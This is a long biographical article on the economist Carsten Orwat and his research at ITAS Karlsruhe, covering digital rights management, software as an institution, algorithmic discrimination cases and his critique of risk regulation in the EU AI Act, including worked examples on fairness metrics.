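# Carsten Orwat: Career and Research at the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis in Karlsruhe

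## Training in economics and early research on information technology

Carsten Orwat (born 1967) is an economist who studies how information technology affects society and how public rules might steer it. Since August 2000 he has worked at the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS) in Karlsruhe, Germany. His best-known work is a 2019 study of discrimination by algorithms, written with a grant from the Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency, Germany's national equality body, which advises and supports people who face discrimination. He had by then spent most of two decades studying other uses of computers, from copy protection on music to monitoring systems in health care. An idea from those years, that software can set and enforce rules for people much as laws and institutions do, is important to all his later work.

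Technology assessment is research on a technology's likely effects on society, done to inform public decisions about it. ITAS does this work with staff from fields ranging from science and engineering to philosophy and sociology, according to the German research portal Wihoforschung. When Orwat arrived, the institute belonged to Forschungszentrum Karlsruhe, a large research centre. According to a project partner's profile, *Karlsruhe Institute of Technology*, the centre merged with the University of Karlsruhe on 1 October 2009 to form the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT).

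For more than 25 years, ITAS has also run the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB), which advises the federal parliament on technology. It now does so together with partner organisations. Economists at ITAS therefore work close to lawmakers, and Orwat's early publications include reports in TAB's series.

### From environmental research to electronic media

Orwat studied economics at the Ruhr University in Bochum and received his doctorate from the economics faculty at Jena. His author page, *Carsten Orwat*, at EconBiz, a library catalogue for economics, lists ten publications from 1996 to 2003. Two appeared in a series on applied environmental research (*Schriften zur angewandten Umweltforschung*) and two in the Jena faculty's discussion papers. One is a working report of the Academy for Technology Assessment in Baden-Württemberg. TAB published two more, a full study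 and a background paper.

The environmental series is the best clue to what he worked on before software, though a series name is weak evidence of a book's argument. Four of the ten publications date from 1996 and 1997, well before he came to Karlsruhe. He seems to have moved to information technology when he took the job there. A second short biography, *Carsten Orwat*, from the academic publisher IGI Global, describes his projects at ITAS as technology assessment and innovation research, mainly on information and communication technologies.

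### Copy protection as a rule that enforces itself

The first large project Orwat led dealt with digital rights management (DRM), the technical locks that control what a buyer can do with a digital film, song or book. He headed INDICARE ("Informed Dialogue about Consumer Acceptability of DRM Solutions in Europe") from March 2004 to February 2006, with funding from the European Commission. According to ITAS's project page, the institute had the idea for the project and coordinated three partners: a Berlin market research firm, a technical laboratory in Budapest and the Institute for Information Law at the University of Amsterdam.

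Natali Helberger, one of the Amsterdam lawyers, edited the project's main survey of the field, *Digital Rights Management and Consumer Acceptability* (Helberger, Dufft and colleagues, 2004). Orwat was one of its eight authors. She and Orwat also worked on a 2005 supplement and a guide for consumers, and she co-authored his 2010 article on software as an institution.

*Digital Rights Management* (Böhle and Orwat 2006), an introduction that Orwat wrote with his ITAS colleague Knud Böhle for a special issue on the subject, illustrates this kind of lock with the regional codes on DVDs. Someone buys a film in the United States and brings it home to Germany, where a German player will not play it because of its regional code. The buyer has paid for the disc and has not pirated anything. The player automatically enforces the film company's decision about where its customers may watch, without a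 warning letter or a court, and the buyer has nobody to whom they could explain the circumstances.

Böhle and Orwat define DRM as a control technology meant to ensure that people use digital works only under conditions the provider has specified. They trace the demand for it to a loss of control. Copying a book or a tape used to take time and money, and the copy was worse than the original, so the physical medium itself limited copying. Digital files and the internet removed those limits. Media companies then wanted to replace them with artificial scarcity, which they considered necessary for a market in digital goods.

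Most problems with digital rights management (DRM) arise because its software rules differ from the copyright law they are meant to protect. A file stays locked even after its copyright term ends, and the lock can block uses that the law allows without the owner's permission. If a provider shuts down its service or stops maintaining the system, a whole collection can suddenly become useless. Böhle and Orwat add that the locks hinder second-hand sales and the work of archives, which have to convert old files into new formats to keep them readable. They also list privacy among the complaints, because some systems build profiles of what people watch and hear.

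Böhle and Orwat acknowledge that the comparison with law has a limit. No digital lock is completely secure, many are easy to break, and instructions for breaking them spread as fast as the films and songs. Legislators responded by making it illegal to get around the locks. Böhle and Orwat call this arrangement, in which software enforces the provider's conditions but depends on the law to protect it, a "technical-legal" paradigm.

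They did not think control was bad in itself, since it also makes new services and more varied products possible. In 2006, they thought the side effects could still be reversed through different business models, a different technical design or changes in the law. In their view, these alternatives still had to be compared systematically, with an estimate of each one's own side effects and chances of adoption, which is close to what technology assessment does.

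In July 2004 the newsletter of the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi) described INDICARE as an attempt to make DRM more acceptable to consumers, and Stalder (2004) passed the item on to a mailing list under the title *EU sponsors pro-DRM PR*. The suspicion had some basis, since the project did ask under what conditions consumers would accept DRM, and the programme that funded it existed to increase the distribution of European digital content. But the results were not promotional. Six months later, EDRi's *INDICARE releases report on DRM and consumers* (2005) said that the project's first report showed how little weight the interests of consumers carried. The project's survey of 4,852 internet users in seven countries concluded that people urgently needed information about DRM and copyright, as the Dutch legal site IE-Forum reported in *Onderzoek* (2005).

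Orwat took an economist's view of DRM. In a 2005 ITAS press release, he argued that it had hardly caught on because companies and legislators had neglected what consumers need, and that fair design was the key to commercial success. His article with Böhle a year later makes this harder to believe, since copy protection could evidently spread without being fair. They wrote that most people had already dealt with DRM, knowingly or not, and that seven of the ten top CD albums of 2003 carried copy protection.

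### Rules for machines, and machines that make rules

While INDICARE was running, Orwat also led a smaller project on grid computing, in which many organisations pool their computers and share the capacity. Such sharing requires rules on who gets access, who pays, who checks quality and who owns the results, and ITAS's *Socio-economic Challenges of Grid Computing* names those rules as the project's main subject.

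Orwat used "institution" here in the economic sense of a rule or set of rules that people can expect others to follow. Orwat and Holtmann (2004) explain in *Sozio-ökonomische Herausforderung des Grid-Computing* that such rules channel behaviour, which makes the results of one's own actions, and of dealings with others, easier to predict. This reduces friction and the effort of coordination, so people have more reason to exchange things at all. For example, a laboratory will lend its computers to strangers more readily if it knows what it will get in return.

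His work on health care looked at institutions from another side, as something that decides whether a technology spreads. The project, PerCoMed, ran from 2005 to 2007 and dealt with pervasive computing, meaning networked computers that disappear into everyday objects and surroundings. Germany's federal research ministry paid for it, and its aim, in the words of IZT's *Pervasive computing in networked medical care*, was a "case-based analysis of opportunities and risks" for the different groups concerned. (IZT, an institute for futures studies in Berlin, was a partner.)

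The most visible product was a literature review, *Towards pervasive computing in health care*, published in the journal *BMC Medical Informatics and Decision Making*. Orwat, Graefe and Faulwasser searched four scientific databases and went through journals by hand for the years 2002 to 2006. Because the literature had no clear definition of pervasive computing, they wrote their own criteria for which systems counted. They included prototypes, pilot and case studies, clinical trials and systems already in routine use. The search produced 69 articles describing 67 systems, which they sorted by project stage and other features. They also collected reported experiences of putting the systems into use. The totals depend on their criteria, and a stricter definition would have given fewer systems. The results are best read as an overview of what researchers were building in the years just before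 the smartphone.

Two companion articles in German addressed the obstacles. *Der Umgang mit Barrieren bei der Einführung von Pervasive Computing* (Graefe, Orwat and Faulwasser 2008) presented selected results of the review to readers new to the field, focusing on barriers to introduction. *Finanzierungsfragen des Pervasive Computing im Gesundheitswesen* (Orwat and Panova 2008) covered financing, starting from the premise that the rules for reimbursing medical services strongly affect which innovations succeed, since even a device that works well may fail if no insurer will pay for its use.

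*Software als Institution und ihre Gestaltbarkeit* ("Software as an institution and how it can be shaped") treats software as an institution in its own right. Orwat published the article in 2010 in *Informatik-Spektrum*, a German computer science magazine, with fourteen co-authors, including Helberger and the lawyer Oliver Raabe. A page of KIT's centre for applied legal studies, ZAR, lists "Software als Institution" as a project with Raabe as a contact.

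The argument starts from the observation that software regulates more and more of the dealings between people. Scholars of institutions already have methods for studying how rules work, what effects they have and how they might be designed differently. Orwat and his co-authors ask how far those methods apply to software, and what this implies about software's effects as a regulator and the ways to shape it.

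The DVD player's regional code shows why the question is worth asking. An economist who encounters a rule wants to know who made it, whom it binds, how it is enforced and what it would take to change it. The film industry made the regional code, which binds every buyer. The player enforces it with legal backing, and buyers have no say in it. An engineer who treats the code as just another product feature would probably ask none of these questions. The economist's approach also suggests where to intervene, because rules written into a product could have been written differently.

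### Infrastructures and networks

Orwat then moved from single products to systems on which a whole society depends. *Technology Assessment of Software-Intensive Critical Infrastructures* (Orwat, 2011), a paper for a workshop at the annual conference of the German computer science society, starts from the expectation that critical infrastructures will rely on software more than ever before. Developers and politicians hope for new functions and more efficient use of resources. Orwat warns that more software also makes a system more complex and couples its parts more tightly, so that a problem in one part can spread to another before anyone understands it.

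He adds two risks that have less to do with code. The arrangements for governing such a system may be so complicated that they fail, and technology and governance may develop out of step. He proposes that technology assessment should study how the two interact. The paper is a research agenda without measurements, but it already uses the term "systemic" risks, around which he later organised his work on artificial intelligence.

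Five years later, he and Roland Bless, a computer scientist at KIT, brought a similar concern to network engineers in "Values and Networks" (2016), on the relationship between social values and communication networks. The paper appeared in *ACM SIGCOMM Computer Communication Review*, an unusual place for an economist to publish. His Rankless profile, compiled automatically from a database of scholarly literature, lists the same journal among his outlets, along with 17 papers and 159 citations. These modest figures are a poor measure of his output because so much of it went into project reports and German-language magazines, which such databases tend to cover badly.

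Orwat and Armin Grunwald, who then headed ITAS, wrote "Technology Assessment of Information and Communication Technologies", an overview chapter on the field in which Orwat had been working. IGI Global published it in 2018 and again in 2019. Orwat and Grunwald date the first technology assessments of information technology to the 1970s.

By 2018 Orwat was working on discrimination by algorithms. The subject has a plausible connection to the regional code, since in both cases a private company or a public office puts a rule into software, which applies it automatically to large numbers of people who have little chance to object. But this connection is inferred from the publications. The abstract of the 2010 article does not mention discrimination, and there is no known statement in which Orwat traces the later work to the earlier. The cases also differ in an important way, because a program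 that learns from data may treat people differently under a rule that nobody wrote down, whereas somebody chose the regional code and could say exactly what it forbids.

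## Discrimination by algorithms: the study for the Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency

In 2018 the Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency funded a one-year project at ITAS on how software that sorts people can discriminate against them. Orwat led the project, and Reinhard Heil and Oliver Siemoneit were the other team members. According to ITAS's *Risks of discrimination by algorithms*, they collected known cases, looked for the causes and types of discrimination in them, and compared possible remedies with existing law. Oliver Raabe, the lawyer who had co-written the 2010 article on software as an institution, helped check the legal passages.

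The German study came out in 2019 with Orwat as sole author, and an English translation, *Risks of Discrimination through the Use of Algorithms*, followed in August 2020. In a passage on software that steers behaviour, the study cites his 2010 article and gives digital rights management as an example of a "hard" control, which makes breaking the rule technically impossible.

### Forty-seven cases

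The evidence comes mainly from a literature review that ran from February 2018 to July 2019. Orwat also questioned equality bodies in other European countries by email. He describes 47 cases. KIT's press release *The Risk of Being Discriminated by the Algorithm* (2019) also gives this figure. Eleven cases concern general AI techniques such as face and speech recognition, eight concern working life, and seven concern advertising and search engines. The rest come from housing, retail, banking, medicine, transport, welfare, education, policing and the courts.

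The first case is a recruiting program that Amazon began developing in 2014 to find and rate CVs on the web. Its developers trained it on CVs from the previous ten years, most of them from men, and it learned to mark down CVs that contained the word "women's" or the names of two all-female schools. The developers made adjustments but could not be sure that the program would not disadvantage women in some other way. Amazon disbanded the team in 2017. According to the press report on which the account is based, recruiters had looked at the program's recommendations but had not fully relied on them.

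A Finnish case went as far as a ruling. A man shopping online applied for credit from the lender Svea Ekonomi, whose software refused him based on a score that used sex, mother tongue, age and place of residence. Men scored lower than women because men in the lender's data had more often had trouble repaying, and Finnish speakers scored lower than Swedish speakers. The applicant had no record of default, and he would have received the loan if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker.

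Finland's anti-discrimination ombudsman took the case to the national equality tribunal. The lender replied that it was pursuing a legitimate aim and that checking payslips or tax certificates did not suit fast, automated credit. The tribunal called the practice multiple discrimination, prohibited it and set a fine of 100,000 euros. It objected mainly that the lender had judged the man by other people's payment behaviour without looking at his own.

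### A correct average and a reliable borrower

Orwat uses the term "algorithmic differentiation" for dividing people into classes with the help of algorithms and then treating the classes differently, for example in prices, jobs, loans or freedoms. Differentiation can be harmless, as with a student discount, but it becomes discrimination when it unjustifiably disadvantages someone in connection with a protected characteristic. Germany's General Equal Treatment Act, which covers work and access to goods and services, protects ethnic origin, sex, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation.

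It is difficult to decide whether a disadvantage is unjustified. If a criterion looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group, a company can defend it under the act by naming a legitimate aim and showing that the criterion is a suitable and necessary means to it. The defence fails if a milder means would have worked as well, or if the only justification is saving money.

Most of the cases fit the pattern that economists in the 1970s called statistical discrimination. A decision-maker wants to know something about a person that is hard to find out, such as how productive they will be or whether they will repay a loan. The decision-maker therefore relies on a proxy, an observable feature that tends to accompany the hidden one, and treats each person as typical of the people who share it. This can happen without any dislike of the group. The proxy may be a protected characteristic, such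 as age, or it may correlate with one, as part-time work does with being a woman.

An invented example shows why this can be rational for a lender and still be unfair to the applicant. Suppose 100 people from one district apply for a loan, and 15 of them will default. The lender earns 100 euros on each repaid loan and loses 900 euros on each default. Lending to everyone would earn it 8,500 euros and lose it 13,500, a net loss of 5,000 euros. Checking each applicant individually would cost 100 euros per person, or 10,000 euros in total, which is more than the 85 good borrowers would bring in. So the lender refuses the whole district, including the 85 people who would repay, one of whom is a woman who has never missed a payment. In a neighbouring district only 5 in 100 default, so the lender makes money by accepting everyone there, including the five who will not repay.

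The lender's figures are accurate in this example, and the woman cannot show that she is an exception. Orwat reports a similar real case from Belgium, where the energy supplier EDF Luminus refused to supply electricity in a postcode area with many bad payers, regardless of each household's finances. The Belgian equality body told him about the case while it was still under investigation.

Machine learning replaces the single proxy with a model that may weigh hundreds of variables. Developers choose an outcome to predict, feed the program past examples, let it adjust the weights until its predictions fit them, and test the result on data they held back. Using more variables could help the woman in the example, because her payment record might now outweigh her address. Orwat mentions the hope, which White House economists raised in 2015, that richer data would make protected characteristics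 unattractive as criteria.

However, more variables also mean more correlations with protected characteristics, many of which nobody notices. Deleting the characteristic therefore does little to prevent discrimination. In one case Orwat describes, researchers removed first names and pronouns from 397,340 online biographies and trained programs to assign an occupation to each. The programs' accuracy still followed the existing imbalance between men and women in each occupation. A complex model is also harder to explain, so a rejected loan applicant may not learn which facts about her affected the decision.

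### Faults in the system and harms without a fault

Orwat divides the causes into two kinds, though he acknowledges that they are connected. The first is technical faults, starting with the choice of what to predict. A company that wants to predict who will be a good employee has to choose a measure. If it chooses length of service, it will give lower scores to groups that change jobs more often, including women, however well they work. A widely used American program for allocating extra medical care had a similar flaw. It accurately predicted patients' costs, but Black patients cost the health system less than equally ill white patients, so they were less likely to be selected.

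Training data can carry old discrimination into new decisions, as happened at Amazon. Police records are also skewed because officers find more offences where they patrol more, so a program trained on those records may send them back to the same streets. Developers could also choose biased data on purpose and then point out that their model contains no protected characteristic. Competition will not necessarily remove the problem. Following the legal scholar Pauline Kim, Orwat argues that a discriminating system may be accurate enough that its owner never questions it, and that some systems are efficient because they discriminate.

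Better engineering cannot remove his second kind of cause, because the harm comes from sorting people at all. Refusing the reliable borrower a loan is an example of what he calls injustice by generalisation, a concept he takes from the lawyer Gabriele Britz's work on statistical discrimination. The lender's savings and the wrong done to the borrower cannot be measured in the same unit, so he thinks legislatures have to decide which generalisations are acceptable. He wants them to consider what is at stake, since a mistaken prison sentence is much more serious than a mistaken advertisement.

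Disadvantages can also accumulate. The same people may be judged by the same unfavourable proxy when they look for a flat, a job and a loan, and each refusal makes the next one more likely. If they come to expect rejection, they may no longer think it worth training for a better job.

The last of these harms concerns dignity. Orwat starts from Kant's principle that one may use other people for one's own ends but never merely as means. On this reading, respecting people involves treating them in a way they could reasonably accept or refuse. People judged by a correlation, like the Finnish applicant, have little basis for doing either, because the company itself may be unable to say why people like them get a lower score.

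Orwat does not claim that injustice by generalisation is new, and it applies equally to a fixed retirement age, which needs no computer. He argues that software makes such sorting cheap enough to spread into areas where people used to receive equal treatment or an individual hearing, and that one biased system affects everyone it processes, whereas a prejudiced clerk affects only the people whose cases he handles. The dignity argument is strongest against decisions that nobody explains. A lender that disclosed its criteria and let applicants respond to them would avoid much of this objection, though the reliable borrower might still be refused a loan. Judging everyone individually, however, costs more and, as Orwat concedes, may require people to reveal more about their private lives.

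### Consent, documentation and the powers of equality bodies

Many of Orwat's proposals follow from his observation that the law leaves affected people to defend themselves, which they usually cannot do. Under European data protection law, a person's consent can make it lawful to process their data. But they have to give it at the start, when they can hardly foresee which decisions others will later base on the data. Orwat proposes that anyone using automated decisions should have to explain the likely effects beforehand, including the risk of discrimination. This would also force them to examine that risk.

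The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects. It makes wide exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law permits or to which the person has explicitly agreed. The ban also does not apply if a human has a real say in the decision. To close part of this gap, Orwat suggests that a decision should count as automated, even if a human took part, when the official or employee cannot understand and explain the computer's recommendation. He also wants people to be able to present their side before the decision. To keep the savings from automation, companies could automate this step as well, for instance by letting customers assign themselves to openly described categories.

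Discrimination by algorithms is also hard to prove. The Equal Treatment Act eases the burden of proof, but claimants must first show that they were treated differently and produce evidence that a protected characteristic was probably the reason. Someone who sees only their own personalised offer has nothing to compare it with. In Denmark, the equality body learned of men-only job advertisements on Facebook only because people who could see them reported them. The Danish Institute for Human Rights can bring such a case without an individual complainant, while the German agency had no right to sue, investigate or demand documents.

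Orwat therefore recommends a duty to document systems prone to discrimination and a legal right for the agency to see the documents when it suspects a violation. Associations should be able to sue on behalf of many people. The agency should test online platforms without waiting for a complaint, and public authorities should have to consult it before they buy risky systems. He does not ask for a new general ban in employment and civil law, because the existing one applies whether or not an algorithm is involved.

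KIT emphasized prevention when it presented the study. Orwat told the university that the goal was algorithms "discrimination-free by design", which would require checks during development. This goal is slightly at odds with the second half of his analysis, according to which no design removes the harm.

### How far the evidence reaches

In a footnote in the introduction, Orwat warns that his collection is not systematic. It leaves out the numerous applications that do not discriminate, so it cannot show how common discrimination is. The number 47 also needs care because six of the cases concern advertising on Facebook, and several of the lawsuits among them ended in a joint settlement in March 2019. A few other cases do not show discrimination. In a randomised trial in Los Angeles, for example, researchers found no difference in the share of arrests that fell on minorities between police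 patrols planned by an algorithm and those planned by a human analyst.

Unlike most of the other cases, that trial also allows a comparison between the program and human decision-makers. A biased program may still be an improvement on the people it replaces. Orwat acknowledges that human decisions are often prejudiced, but his material rarely allows him to say whether the program or the people are worse.

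In 2019, the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and his co-authors turned this into an argument for algorithms. They wrote that a human decision-maker is the "ultimate black box", whose real reasons nobody can inspect. A decision rule in software has to be explicit, so an investigator can run it again with one detail changed, such as the applicant's sex, and see whether the result changes. This could make discrimination easier to prove in court than with conventional statistics.

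Orwat does not dispute the logic, but he points out that it depends on access to the algorithm and the data, which companies often refuse by citing trade secrets. In many of his cases, researchers got around this by testing from outside, and found unequal treatment by creating fictitious users or sending thousands of automated queries. But outside tests need expertise and money, fail where the results are not public, and often cannot identify the cause. One team found that Google's services showed advertisements for better-paid jobs less often to users whose gender was set to female, and could not establish whether Google, the advertisers or other users' behaviour was responsible.

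The company Synthesis Forschung developed a formula for Austria's employment service that sorts jobseekers into three groups by their chances of finding work, and the formula became public. *Mögliche Diskriminierung durch algorithmische Entscheidungssysteme und maschinelles Lernen* (Kolleck and Orwat, 2020) explains that the formula deducts points for being a woman and deducts more for care duties, but applies the care deduction only to women. Kolleck and Orwat suspect that without publication, the public would neither have learned of this nor criticised it. The written rule made unequal treatment easy to see, as Kleinberg's group would predict, but only because outsiders could read it. Since the service gave the middle group the most support, whether women lost out depended on what caseworkers and training programmes did with the scores.

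### The paper for parliament, the dignity chapter and the reform of the law

Alma Kolleck and Orwat wrote that paper for TAB, the parliament's technology assessment office, after the Bundestag's research committee asked for an overview of the debate. It appeared in October 2020 and takes some passages directly from the 2019 study, but it covers four main cases instead of 47 and pays more attention to how people use a computer's advice. Orwat had warned that officials tend to adopt recommendations because departing from them takes effort. Kolleck and Orwat add contrasting psychological research, which found that people who have seen a program make a mistake often trust it less than a human who makes more mistakes. Some professionals also adjust what they enter until the output matches their own opinion.

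The TAB paper lists mandatory labels for automated systems as one option that could make their use transparent. Orwat was more skeptical in the earlier study, where he doubted that labels would help people protect themselves because a label shows only that a system exists, not what its consequences are.

The TAB paper also misstates a figure about COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether an offender will commit another crime. The study correctly reports the journalists' finding that, among defendants whom the police did not arrest again, the program had rated 45 per cent of Black people as high risk, against 23 per cent of white people. The TAB summary instead gives 45 per cent as the share of high-risk Black offenders who did not reoffend. The disagreement over whether COMPAS is fair concerns this kind of distinction.

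Kolleck and Orwat state that no well-documented case of algorithmic discrimination in Germany was publicly known. Their closest example is a newspaper report about a solvent teacher in Hanover who could not get a mobile phone contract, apparently because of the district he lived in. The proposals for German law therefore rested largely on American cases and a few from other European countries. The lack of German cases does not refute the proposals, since Orwat argues partly that victims rarely notice the discrimination, but it meant that legislators had no prominent German case to respond to.

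In 2024 Orwat returned to the ethical side with a 26-page chapter on algorithmic differentiation and discrimination "from the viewpoint of human dignity", in a German collection on AI and ethical responsibility edited by Michael Reder. Dignity, the subject of the chapter, had been one item in the study's list of social risks.

In 2023 the agency published *Automatisch benachteiligt* ("Automatically disadvantaged"), a legal opinion by the law professors Indra Spiecker genannt Döhmann and Emanuel Towfigh. Spiecker had criticized the Austrian formula in a 2018 article that Orwat cites. The opinion overlaps with Orwat's proposals on disclosure and proof. Orwat had thought that the Equal Treatment Act already covered decisions made with algorithms, but Spiecker and Towfigh wanted the act's ban on discrimination to name automated decision systems expressly. The governing coalition had promised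 in 2021 to close gaps in the act, but it broke up in November 2024 without passing that reform.

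## Regulating AI risks to fundamental rights

Orwat's discrimination study ended with proposals for German law. By the time its English translation appeared in 2020, the European Commission was preparing EU-wide rules on AI. Orwat's next project, Governance of and by Algorithms (GOAL), dealt with how such rules should work. It ran from 2019 to 2021 and was funded by Germany's federal research ministry. The name refers to both the rules that govern algorithms and the use of algorithms to govern people, which had interested him since his work on copy protection.

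Thomas Hoeren's group of lawyers at the University of Münster also took part. Their institute, ITM, reports that GOAL held an online conference in April 2021 with about 80 participants. Orwat's co-authors at ITAS were Jutta Jahnel, Christian Wadephul and Jascha Bareis, who had studied political theory. Anja Folberth joined them from the political science institute at Heidelberg.

The group first surveyed other researchers' proposals in *Tackling problems, harvesting benefits* (2022), a systematic review of 73 peer-reviewed journal articles from 2016 to 2020. The group examined which harms to society these researchers described, to whom they assigned responsibility for regulation and which instruments they recommended, including bans, approval procedures, technical standards and duties to disclose information. It concluded that the debate was still immature and unclear. It also compared the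 recommendations with the Commission's April 2021 proposal for the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), which came too late for any of the articles to discuss.

### Why someone has to choose

The group's main paper is about what kind of risk AI regulation is supposed to reduce, a question they found missing from this literature. Orwat, Bareis and colleagues criticised the Commission's proposal in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022). The journal version, *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), applies the same argument to the Act that the EU adopted in June 2024.

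The argument starts from the premise that any risk regulation must define what counts as harm and how much of it is too much. If an authority limits a chemical in drinking water without defining these, its decisions are arbitrary and companies cannot tell whether they comply. Toxicologists can help set the limit by measuring the dose at which people fall ill.

When software makes decisions about people, much of the possible harm is to rights and values such as equal treatment, privacy and dignity. Researchers can find out why a program discriminates, but they cannot determine by experiment how much discrimination to tolerate. They also often don't know what to measure, because each of these rights has several legitimate interpretations. The group calls this normative ambiguity, a term from risk research. Somebody has to choose an interpretation before anyone can assess the risk, and the choice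 affects who gets protection. According to Orwat and colleagues, the proposed Act left many of these choices to the companies that develop AI systems and to private standards bodies.

The contrast with chemicals is perhaps a matter of degree. A toxicologist can estimate how many people a dose will make ill but cannot say how many illnesses a society should accept. Still, people who disagree about privacy may not even agree on what to count, whereas both sides in a dispute over drinking water count the same illnesses.

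### Dignity and privacy

Human dignity is inviolable under German constitutional law, so nobody may weigh it against other interests. Lawyers explain the right with the "object formula", which forbids treating a person as a mere object of other people's purposes. Orwat had argued in the discrimination study that software may come close to treating people this way when it judges them by data about others. But according to Orwat and colleagues, nobody has yet turned the formula into criteria that a developer could apply. For example, companies have scored their customers for decades, but it is unclear how comprehensive a profile must be to violate dignity.

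The group suggests that a ban on automated decisions could be appropriate when the organisation using the system cannot explain the criteria and their weights to the person affected, or when the decision concerns something essential to a decent life. It also argues that the human overseeing such a system should consider the individual's situation and give reasons for the decision, as well as checking that the software works.

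Germany's Constitutional Court developed the right to informational self-determination from a 1983 judgment on the national census. Many people understand it as control over one's own data, which the law protects by requiring consent and letting people correct or delete data that others hold about them. On another reading, it protects people's freedom to form their own identity and to act without worrying about the consequences of data processing they cannot follow.

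The two readings can lead to different results. If a call centre uses software to infer employees' moods from their voices, and every employee has freely agreed, there may be little to object to on the first reading. On the second, the harm begins when employees start to monitor how they sound.

Common technical measures of privacy are narrower than either reading. One is k-anonymity, which requires each person in a data set to match at least k − 1 others on the features that could identify them. Another, differential privacy, limits how much any one person's data can change a published result. The group objects that such measures reduce privacy to anonymity or secrecy. In the call centre, these measures would not detect that the employees had become more guarded.

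### Conflicting definitions of fairness

Developers have also proposed many measures of fairness. Orwat and colleagues mention "demographic parity", which requires the same rate of favourable decisions in each group, and "equalised odds", which requires the same error rates. An invented example, not from the paper, shows why a lender usually cannot satisfy both.

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan. In group A, 80 would repay it, and in group B, 50 would. The lender's software makes errors at the same rates in both groups, approving 90 per cent of the applicants who would repay and 20 per cent of those who would default.

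| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 80 | 50 |
| Of these, approved | 72 | 45 |
| Applicants who would default | 20 | 50 |
| Of these, approved | 4 | 10 |
| Total approved | 76 | 55 |
| Share of approved loans repaid | 95% | 82% |

A reliable applicant has the same chance of approval in either group, so the software meets the standard of equal error rates. But it approves 76 people in group A and only 55 in group B. To match group A, the lender would have to approve 21 more people in group B. Only five of the applicants it refused in that group would repay, so at least 16 of the 21 would default. The lender would then approve more than half of the likely defaulters in group B, compared with a fifth in group A.

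Different numbers would not remove the conflict. Let *p* be the share of a group that would repay, *t* the share of reliable applicants whom the software approves, and *f* the share of defaulters whom it approves. The group's approval rate is *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*, which equals *f* + *p*(*t* − *f*). If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, the approval rates are equal only when *t* = *f*. The software then approves defaulters as often as reliable applicants, which makes it useless as a predictor.

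The software also treats the groups differently on the measure in the last row of the table. The company behind COMPAS, the American program for predicting reoffending, defended it with a measure of this kind, while the journalists who criticised it compared error rates.

The appropriate measure depends partly on why fewer people in group B would repay. If employers have long underpaid group B, equal approval rates may look like a remedy, but loans that people cannot repay also harm them. The group therefore regards choosing a measure as a value judgment that varies with the context. Doctors usually try hardest to avoid missing an illness, whereas criminal courts try hardest to avoid convicting the innocent. Even within medicine, hospital managers may need a concept of fairness between groups, while a doctor treating one patient needs one that fits the individual.

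Their more basic objection is that all these measures assume decisions will be automated. In the example, the software passes a fairness test but still refuses 13 people who would have repaid. A lender that interviewed applicants might have recognised that some of them would repay. The Finnish tribunal in the discrimination study had objected to a similar practice of judging an applicant by other people's payment behaviour.

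### The common good

The fourth example, the common good, is a value rather than a right. Governments often say that AI should serve it, but Orwat and colleagues find no agreed way to test for this. They list several risks that such a test might cover. People who do not know what happens to their data may withdraw from online services and from the political discussions held there. Personalised services may displace those based on solidarity, for instance in health care. Some people may also receive the benefits of AI while others bear its risks.

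The group doubts that the Act protects the common good at all. This example seems weaker than the others because courts have interpreted dignity, privacy and equal treatment for decades, while nobody can sue for a share of the common good. A legislature could reasonably protect the common good through other laws.

### Levels of risk or rights for everyone

The AI Act follows a risk-based approach, with stricter duties for applications it classes as riskier. It bans a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring and manipulation. The next level covers "high-risk" uses, which include analysing CVs, marking school exams and assessing loan applications. Systems with "limited risk", such as chatbots, mainly have to be recognisable as AI, and the Act imposes no binding duties on the rest. Separate rules apply to general-purpose models.

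Providers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, check their data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. Most providers then assess their own compliance. If they find that they comply, they can put the CE mark on the product, which is also used on goods such as toys.

A rights-based approach would instead give people rights, and companies duties, that apply whatever the level of risk. The Commission considered this option when it drafted the Act. Orwat and colleagues point out that the Commission found it would enforce existing fundamental rights law more effectively, but rejected it because of the administrative costs. They infer that lawmakers were willing to accept some violations of rights in return for innovation and savings. Under the Act, people harmed by a system outside the high-risk category receive less protection, although they have the same rights as everyone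 else.

The group nevertheless agrees with the Commission that the law should apply before harm occurs. Its reasons are largely those of Orwat's discrimination study: people affected by software can rarely notice or prove a violation, and even a small error in one system can harm many people before anyone complains. Some systems later learn from data about their own decisions, which can reinforce the error.

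Acting early does not guarantee that anyone will ask whether a system should exist. The group expects providers to reduce risks only to the level they themselves consider acceptable. In *The Developing Law of AI*, the legal scholar Kaminski similarly argues that risk regulation tends to improve a technology without addressing whether anyone should use it.

### Courts, standards and parliaments

A lawyer might reply that this is normal, since all law needs interpretation and broad rights have to stay open so that judges can apply them to new situations. On this view, courts could settle the meaning of fairness case by case, while engineers write technical standards for the details.

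Orwat and colleagues recognise that long experience in the courts has made fundamental rights much more concrete. But a court can rule only if someone sues, and each judgment concerns one set of facts. Clarifying a whole field this way may take years, and developers need to know the rules while they are building a system.

They are more critical of standards. The Act presumes that a provider who follows the official European standards has met the corresponding legal requirements, so whoever writes the standards has considerable power. Private organisations write them, and large companies can afford to take part more easily than the people affected. The group also cites legal scholars who doubt that these organisations have enough experience with fundamental rights. The Commission had noted that technical standards might not fully comply with existing EU law on data protection or discrimination.

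Where the standards leave a question open, the provider decides. Before a court allows a restriction of someone's rights, it has to ask whether a public interest justifies the restriction and whether a less restrictive measure would be enough. A company is more likely to weigh the restriction against its own profit, so it may call the result "proportionate" without applying the court's test.

This is a good answer to the claim that it does not matter who interprets the law. It is less clear that parliaments can take over the interpreting. The group wants major value decisions to go through public debate and legislation before regulators and companies divide up the remaining tasks. But it also believes that the right concept of fairness can vary within a single hospital, and that AI changes quickly enough to upset older legal compromises. No parliament could settle all of this in advance,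 so some delegation seems unavoidable, and the group offers no clear test for which decisions are important enough to reserve for parliaments. Companies also made the same choices before the Act, with fewer duties to document them.

### The adopted Act and its postponement

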